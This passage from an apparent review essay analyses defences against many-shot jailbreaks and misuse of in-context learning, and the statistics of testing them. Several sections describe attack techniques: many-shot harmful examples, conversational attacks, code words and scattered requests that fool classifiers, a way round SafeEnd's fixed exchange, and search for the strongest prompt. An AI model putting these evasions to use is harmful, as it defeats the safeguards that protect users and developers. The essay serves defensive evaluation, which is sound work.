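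### In-context learning as a form of fine-tuning

The explanation that Chen and colleagues offer is that reading harmful examples acts like briefly fine-tuning the model on them. Real fine-tuning on N harmful pairs changes the weights θ to

θ′ = θ − α Σ ∇Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the model's error on the i-th harmful answer, ∇Lᵢ is the direction in weight space that increases this error fastest, and α is the step size. The attacker cannot touch the weights. But earlier theoretical work had shown that the effect of context on one block of a transformer can be rewritten as a small change to that block's weights. If the change resembles the fine-tuning step, the model's internal state Z for question x should move by roughly

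ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

with η as an implied step size. This comes from a first-order approximation, which keeps the part of the effect that is proportional to the step and drops the rest.

The derivation defines the state after reading the examples as the state after a fine-tuning step, then works out the consequences. It therefore does not prove that the two processes are equivalent, though the paper at times calls it a proof. The approximation shows what a small weight update would do, but not whether harmful examples cause that update. Rewriting context as a weight change does not settle this question, because the resulting formula has no term for the error on the harmful answers and depends on the question that follows.

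The formula also does not properly explain why drift grows with the number of harmful examples. If every example pushes the state by the same amount g, adding N pushes and dividing by N gives ηg, so the drift would be the same for two examples as for 200. Dropping the division fixes this, but the total step then grows with N, and a first-order approximation is reliable only for small steps. It would therefore be least reliable for the long prompts that define the attack.

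The idea still suggests a useful measurement. Someone could fine-tune a copy of the model on the same harmful pairs and check whether its internal state moves in the same direction as when the pairs are in the prompt. The paper argues from theory that the two directions match, but it does not report this comparison.

### Why position matters so much

In the proposed account, the added refusal supplies a push in the opposite direction, and the two pushes add up:

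ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples. In their view, safety training maps many kinds of harmful requests to a narrow range of refusals, so an example of a refusal gives a strong, concentrated signal.

But a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so if one refusal could cancel the attack, it should also do so from the front of the prompt, where the attack still succeeded 58.0% of the time. The mixture theory behind In-Context Defense has the same problem, since under it each example is evidence for one source of answers or the other, regardless of the example's position. Both theories need a further assumption, such as that the model gives more weight to recent text.

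Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so text placed after the question cannot change how they represent the question's own tokens. It can change only what comes later, including the point where the reply begins. SafeEnd therefore does not restore the question's earlier representation.

It might instead change which request the model answers. When the model starts writing, the latest request in its prompt is the one about security checks, which an assistant has just declined. The model could repeat the refusal, treat the matter as closed or offer help with something else. LlamaGuard-3, the judge in these tests, would count all these replies as safe, even if the attacker's question had no effect on them.

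The evidence on this possibility is mixed. Llama still solved 77.8% of the mathematics problems with the exchange added, so it can evidently answer a question that comes before the exchange, at least when that question is harmless. But the success rates of Crescendo and X-Teaming, another conversational attack, fell to 0.0% on all four models and both sets of requests. Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o on AdvBench had been 100.0%. It is odd that a defence designed against harmful examples stopped all of these conversational attacks but let about 4% of many-shot attacks through. Each turn in those conversations depends on the one before, so an unrelated exchange may disrupt them whether or not it contains a refusal.

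A developer considering SafeEnd could check this in an afternoon. As one control, they could append a harmless question with an ordinary answer and see whether the attack still fails. As another, they could have people read the replies and count how many refuse the attacker's actual request. The results would also matter for ordinary use, since a user who asks something borderline should get a reply about their question and not about security checks.

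### What an informed attacker could do

Chen and colleagues report no attack designed to get around SafeEnd, and they ask for more adaptive adversaries in future work. SafeEnd adds the same exchange to every prompt, and the paper's appendix prints it, so an attacker could include that exchange in the invented dialogue and then show the assistant returning to the earlier question. SafeEnd withstood Ma and colleagues' attack, which contains refusals that the assistant goes on to abandon. That is only mildly reassuring, because Ma and colleagues wrote those refusals without this defence in mind.

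*AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes another defence that rewrites prompts, is unusually explicit about this limit. It distinguishes attackers who don't know that a defence exists, those who know that one exists but not what it does, and those who know the exact rule. Its experiments cover only the first group, and it claims no robustness against the third. The published tests of SafeEnd and of the cautionary warnings also cover only uninformed attackers. In-Context Defense is the exception. It was tested against an informed attacker, whose success rate on Vicuna was 75%, compared with 4% for an attacker using a ready-made suffix.

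### Screening with a second model

A developer can also leave the prompt unchanged and use classifiers to decide whether to block it or the reply. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic examples, which a model generates from written rules about what is allowed. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the reply as the defended model produces it. The paper lists many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the reply classifier mitigates. This is plausible because a classifier that receives only the reply cannot learn from the harmful examples in the prompt.

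According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited classifiers that judged prompts and replies separately. Some attackers scattered a harmful request among the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

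The replacement is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. People paid to break the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older one and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The older system's rate is about twice as high, but with only two cases for the new system, the difference could easily be chance. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation the system needs. In the final version, a linear probe (a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations) checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and classifier.

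Anthropic reports that this version adds roughly 1% to the computation required and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak (a single strategy that works across most questions in a domain). At the older system's rate, they would have found about four serious weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is therefore stronger for the reductions in computation and refusals than for the gain in robustness. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version without the probe, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

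These totals combine all kinds of jailbreak and give no separate rate for many-shot attacks. The tests also concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier trained on those subjects would probably fail to flag a long prompt that gets the model to insult its user, so a developer would have to write rules and train classifiers for every behaviour it wants to stop. By contrast, the protection from fine-tuning on varied harmful examples carried over to sets of harmful questions that Ackerman and Panickssery had not used in training.

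Screening looks like a serious alternative to ICLGuard for the kind of misuse it addresses. A classifier that recognises forbidden financial news could block the whole query, so the user would get no posterior for ranking labels. It would also work however the user worded the template. But the owner wants ordinary prompts about the same data to keep working, so the classifier would have to recognise demonstrations as well as the data. Si and colleagues compared ICLGuard with other kinds of fine-tuning, but a comparison with such a filter would be more useful to an owner choosing between the two.

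### Protecting an honest user from bad examples

Adding good examples makes more sense when the user is not the attacker. *ICLShield*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, adds selected clean examples to a user's prompt to weaken the influence of poisoned ones inserted by a third party. An honest user has good reason to leave the clean examples in place. But a jailbreaker who controls the rest of the prompt can add harmful examples until they outnumber the clean ones, as happened to the refusals in In-Context Defense.

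### Cost, access and open weights

The defences differ mainly in what the defender must control:

| Defence | What the defender needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before the conversation | Control of the prompt | About 2% more time for two refusals |
| Warnings before and after | Control of the prompt | A few sentences of extra text |
| Refusal after the question | Control of the prompt | About 0.05 seconds per query |
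| Input and output classifiers | Control of the service and two trained classifiers | 23.7% more computing |
| Probe and exchange classifier | The same, plus the model's activations | Roughly 1% more computing |
| Fine-tuning on attacks | The weights | Hours of training, nothing per query |

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can use any of the defences in the first three rows, since they need only text. It could also add its own classifiers, but not a probe, because commercial services don't normally expose activations.

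SafeEnd adds 0.05 seconds to every query for as long as it is in use. Chen and colleagues report that training with MTSA takes 5.5 hours, or 19,800 seconds. SafeEnd uses that much time after about 400,000 queries, which a popular service would pass quickly. The comparison is crude, as training may occupy more hardware than answering does. It suggests that a large service should choose between the methods on effectiveness and side effects, because neither takes much compute at that scale.

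Defences that act on the prompt offer no protection against someone running a model from downloaded weights, because that person writes the entire prompt and can leave out the warning, the refusal and the classifier. ICLGuard's separate module is just as easy to leave out, so only a change to the main weights, like Ackerman and Panickssery's, stays with the model. A business that serves customers from downloaded weights can add a warning or a refusal to protect itself from those customers, but this does not restrict anyone else who has a copy of the model.

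## How to test a defence when the attacker chooses the prompt

Someone attacking ICLGuard, or a model fine-tuned against many-shot jailbreaks, can try many prompts and keep the best one. The published tests of both defences tried only a few kinds of prompt, with 100 test items for each. A reader can conclude little from those scores without knowing how much they could have varied by chance, how well someone could do without the model, and how hard the testers searched for a better prompt.

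### Sampling error

With FP, the financial news dataset, as the forbidden data, the guarded LLaMA-13B classified 31 of 100 sentences correctly. For a score p on n independent items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is 4.6 points here. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the model's accuracy on all sentences of this kind probably lies between 22% and 40%. With 1,000 sentences, the margin would shrink from nine points to three.

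That interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the averages of large samples follow a normal curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with a known true accuracy. At 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The formula is less accurate for scores near zero. For the DPO-trained model's score of 3% on FP, it gives a range from −0.3% to 6.3%, and for a score of 0% it gives no margin of error.

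Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for z = 1.96 is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is 1.0% to 8.5% for the 3% result, 23% to 41% for the 31% result, and 42% to 62% for the 52% that an attacker reached with four demonstrations.

Comparing two prompts takes more care, because both scores may come from the same sentences. The template "The sentiment is" raised accuracy from 31% to 46%. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin of error on the 15-point gain would be about 13 points. If they came from the same 100 sentences, the margin depends on how many answers changed. If 15 wrong answers became right and nothing else changed, the margin is seven points. If 30 became right and 15 became wrong, the gain is the same, but the margin is 13 points. Readers can calculate the margin if testers publish the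 model's answer to every item under each prompt.

None of these margins covers the choice of demonstrations. Si and colleagues drew several sets, using random seeds from 40 to 50, and used the best-scoring set for every test sentence. A different set could give a different score on the same sentences. Pan and colleagues drew a fresh set for each test item, averaged over three templates and used up to 1,350 items per dataset for LLaMA, which gives a much better estimate of typical accuracy. A defence adds another source of variation, since a second training run with the same settings may produce a stronger or weaker one.

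### What guessing would achieve

Si and colleagues count a defence as successful if it brings the model's accuracy close to random guessing. Someone who guesses evenly among three labels is right a third of the time, however common each label is. But a user who knows which label is most common can do better by always choosing it.

In FP, that label is "neutral". For *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Takala and colleagues, 2013), 16 people with a business background labelled about 5,000 sentences from news about companies listed in Helsinki. Five to eight of them read each sentence. The dataset has four versions, which differ in the share of readers who had to agree on a label. In all four, 59% to 62% of sentences are neutral, 25% to 28% positive and 12% to 13% negative.

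Si and colleagues say only that they sampled 100 examples from each dataset. If they sampled at random, about 60 of the FP sentences were neutral, and a user could score about 60% without any model by always answering "neutral". The attacker's 52% would be worse than that, which supports their view that it is too low to use. If they took equal numbers from each class, 52% is 19 points better than guessing.

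Accuracy can also understate how useful a model is when one class dominates. Suppose the sample has 60 neutral, 27 positive and 13 negative sentences. A model that got 36 of the 40 positive and negative sentences right but only 16 of the neutral ones would score 52%, yet a user looking for bad news would still find it valuable. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the scores within each class. It would be 69% for that model and 33% for one that always gave the same answer.

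The original model's 80% may be close to the best possible score, depending on which version of the FP dataset Si and colleagues used. On 150 sentences that all 16 people labelled, pairs of them agreed 75% of the time on average, and they disagreed mostly about whether a sentence was positive or neutral.

The chance baseline also depends on how many labels the user ranks. SST-2 has two classes of film review, so random guessing scores 50%, and the guarded model's 41% is below chance. If the model could also choose "neutral", which is on the printed label list, random guessing among the three labels would score 33%, and 41% would be above chance.

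### Why a very low score gives information away

A user who knows that a model is nearly always wrong can reject its answer and guess among the rest. With L equally common labels and accuracy a, this is right with probability

(1 − a)/(L − 1)

If a user rejects the model's answer and guesses between the other two labels, the expected accuracy is 0.97/2, or 48.5%, for the DPO model, which scored 3%. It is 0.83/2, or 41.5%, for a score of 17%, which ICLGuard reached under several settings. Both beat the 33% expected from guessing among all three labels, and the user needs only a few labelled sentences to discover that the model is worse than chance.

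Information theory gives a fuller measure. Picking one of three equally likely labels takes log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of information. If the model spreads its errors evenly over the two wrong labels, each answer supplies

I = log₂ 3 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/2)

bits about the right one.

| Model's accuracy | User's accuracy with the best use of the answer | Information per answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
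| 3% | 48.5% | 0.42 |
| 17% | 41.5% | 0.10 |
| 31% | 34.5% | 0.002 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 52% | 52% | 0.11 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.66 |

By this measure, a model with 3% accuracy reveals about four times as much information as one with 52%. An accuracy of 17% is about as bad for the owner as 52%. ICLGuard scored 31% in the owner's format, which is close to ideal.

Repeated questions make the leak worse. Suppose a user asks the 3% model about the same sentence with three different sets of demonstrations and chooses the label it names least often. If the errors were evenly spread and the answers independent, the user would be right 81% of the time, about as often as the original model. The gain would be smaller if the model tended to make the same mistakes with each set.

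The user can also exploit FP's uneven classes by choosing "neutral" when the model answers "positive" or "negative", and "positive" when it answers "neutral". If the model's errors are spread evenly, this gives 71% accuracy, compared with 59% for always choosing "neutral".

A low score doesn't necessarily leak information about the correct answer, because a model that avoids the most common label regardless of the input also scores badly. In a table with a row for each true class and a column for each answer, every row has the same mix of answers if the model ignores the input, but the numbers along the diagonal are low if it avoids the correct answer.

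A defence meant to erase the answer should therefore make the rows identical. Si and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They require the guarded model to give "incorrect output probability" on forbidden data, then measure success by how close the model comes to guessing, and later treat drops from 31% to 14% or 17% as improvements. Of the training targets they compared, only the soft distorted label trains the model towards erasing the answer.

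Since ICLGuard assumes that users can read the full posterior, the test should check more than the top answer. The tester could fit a small classifier to the probabilities of the label words on several hundred labelled sentences, then try it on new ones. If the classifier does better than always choosing the most common class, the guarded model's probabilities still contain information about the answer.

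### Searching for the worst prompt

An attacker uses the best prompt rather than an average one, so even small changes in format matter. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only features such as punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. On LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning.

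A task's spread is its highest accuracy over a set of prompt formats minus its lowest. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. The spread persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. Ten formats give only a lower bound on the spread, because testing more can't reduce it. These are older models, but Si and colleagues ran most of their tests on LLaMA-13B, which is older still.

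Trying every format on every test item is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues search within a fixed budget:

1. Keep a probability distribution over the accuracy of each format, based on its results so far.
2. Draw one value from each distribution.
3. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items.
4. Update its distribution and repeat.

The search soon stops testing unpromising formats. It uses half its queries to find the best format and half to find the worst, but an attacker needs only the first half. It works without access to the model's weights. On GPT-3.5, it covered 320 formats for less than $10 per task on average and found gaps of up to 56 points between the best and worst formats. A tester could run the same search over templates, label words and numbers of demonstrations.

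The search for an attack prompt has to use the guarded model. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model is only weakly related to its performance on another, so the best prompt for the original model may be a poor attack on the guarded one. The ranking of two models can also change with the format. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Comparing two defences with a single format can therefore mislead, even on a large test set.

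The highest score among many prompts tends to overstate that prompt's true accuracy, because it is partly due to chance. Suppose 100 templates all have a true accuracy of 31% and the tester scores each on 100 sentences. If the errors are independent, the best will score about 43%. The tester should choose the best prompt on one set of sentences and report its score on another.

The attacker's best result across several prompts also has to be measured differently for classification and jailbreaking. A user classifying tweets can't tell which answers are correct, so they have to choose one prompt, or one way of combining prompts, for the whole collection. Counting the defence as having failed on a sentence whenever any template labels it correctly would be far too strict. In a task with three labels, three templates that each always gave a different label would "succeed" on every sentence.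 A jailbreaker can read the reply and see whether it worked, so the right measure for jailbreaking is the share of harmful questions on which at least one prompt within the budget succeeds.

Recent work on jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, suggests that it matters to test defences with attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks broke 12 published defences. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language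 Models* (2026) describes a search of more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, in which every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

These results make a low attack score on a few fixed prompts weak evidence that a defence against in-context learning would hold, though they don't show that a particular defence would fail. A robustness figure should come with the number of prompts and queries tried, and whether the attacker saw probabilities or only text. A curve of the best attack score against the number of queries is better still, because it shows whether the attack was still improving when the testers stopped.

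### Probabilities and judged replies

In many-shot attacks, the negative log-likelihood of a prepared harmful answer can fall before any attack succeeds, which can warn testers that longer prompts may succeed. Judging the model's replies is a less sensitive test. If none of its replies to 100 questions are harmful, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of harmful replies still extends to 3.7%.

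But a small change in average NLL can accompany a very large change in behaviour. Take a harmful answer of 100 tokens, where the first token decides whether the model complies. Suppose each of the other 99 has an NLL of 1, and the examples in the prompt raise the first token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of the first token | 6.91 | 0.69 |
| NLL of the other 99 tokens | 99 | 99 |
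| Average per token | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The model has gone from almost never starting this answer to starting it half the time, yet the average has fallen by only 6%. If the first token's probability were 0.5 at every prompt length, the curve would be flat, but the model would still begin the harmful answer half the time. A flat curve therefore shows that adding examples doesn't help the attacker, but the attack may still succeed.

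The level of the curve is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the kind of answer. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery attacked the untrained Llama 3.1 with 48 examples and made-up role tags. The prepared insults were less probable per token than the answers to one set of harmful questions, but the model insulted users far more often than it answered those questions.

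Testers can get more from NLL by reporting the first few tokens separately and by comparing the harmful answer with a prepared refusal to the same question. The difference between the two log-probabilities indicates whether the model leans towards answering or refusing, and partly cancels out any general change in its style. To find out what the model does, testers still need to sample several replies per question, have them judged, and have a person check some of the judge's decisions. When Ackerman and Panickssery had judges compare two models' replies, they showed each pair in both orders so that a judge's preference for the first or second position would cancel out.

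### A test grid

A tester could vary the following features of the prompt, starting with one at a time:

| Feature | Guard on forbidden data | Defence against many-shot jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 | 0, 4, 16, 64, 256 and as many as the context window holds |
| Template or role tags | The owner's template and nine others, some with an instruction that explains the task | Real tags, translated tags, swapped tags, and made-up tags inside one user message |
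| Label words or answers | The owner's labels, capitalised forms, synonyms with no word in common, and letters | Short and long answers, so that the number of examples and the prompt's length vary separately |
| Source of the examples | Random sentences, and those most similar to the test sentence | The question's own topic, a mix of other topics, and harmless exchanges |
| Additions | Calibration, and a vote over several prompts | A second jailbreak, invented approval from the user, and refusals that the assistant abandons |

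Every row should include some settings that are absent from the defence's training data, or the test will measure only how well the model remembers the settings it was trained on. Pan and colleagues found that even abstract labels carry associations from pretraining. For example, "0" tends to be associated with negative. When the labels are letters, the tester should therefore rotate which letter stands for which class.

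The combinations matter most, because they are untested on ICLGuard. The column for forbidden data contains just over 500 of them, excluding the last row. Testing each one on 100 sentences would take about 52,000 queries. A search with a limit on queries, like the one Sclar and colleagues used, could find strong combinations with far fewer. The tester would then run the best five on 1,000 new sentences, split equally between the classes, and repeat the whole test on at least three separately trained copies of the guard.

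Every score needs a matching score from the undefended model on the same prompt. Otherwise, a low result could mean that the defence worked or that the prompt was poor to begin with. If U is the undefended model's score, G the guarded model's and b the best score possible without a model, then

remaining benefit = (G − b)/(U − b)

With equal classes, b is 33%. If the undefended model scored 80% with four demonstrations, the attacker's 52% would mean that 40% of the model's benefit remained. On a random sample of FP, b is about 59% and the same 52% gives a negative number, which is another reason to balance the test set. For jailbreaks, the tester can report the success rates on the defended and undefended models side by side, since an attack that fails on the undefended model cannot show whether the defence works.

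The tester should run each prompt format on harmless tasks as well as forbidden ones. Si and colleagues tried new templates, labels and numbers of demonstrations only on the forbidden data, so it is unclear whether the defence interferes with permitted tasks when an honest user words a prompt differently. The harmless tasks should include one on permitted data similar to the forbidden data, such as other business news, and one with arbitrary labels that the model has to learn from the prompt. For a many-shot defence, the tester should use long ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look dangerous, and worked examples of a rule unlike any in the training data.

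Ackerman and Panickssery tested more of this grid than Si and colleagues did, but they did not search for the strongest prompt.

The owner should set a pass mark before the test. If the limit is 40% balanced accuracy, the best attack must score 37% or less on 1,000 sentences for the whole confidence interval to stay within the limit. The owner should also limit how much worse the model may do on harmless tasks, because a model that answered every prompt with random words would pass the attack test.
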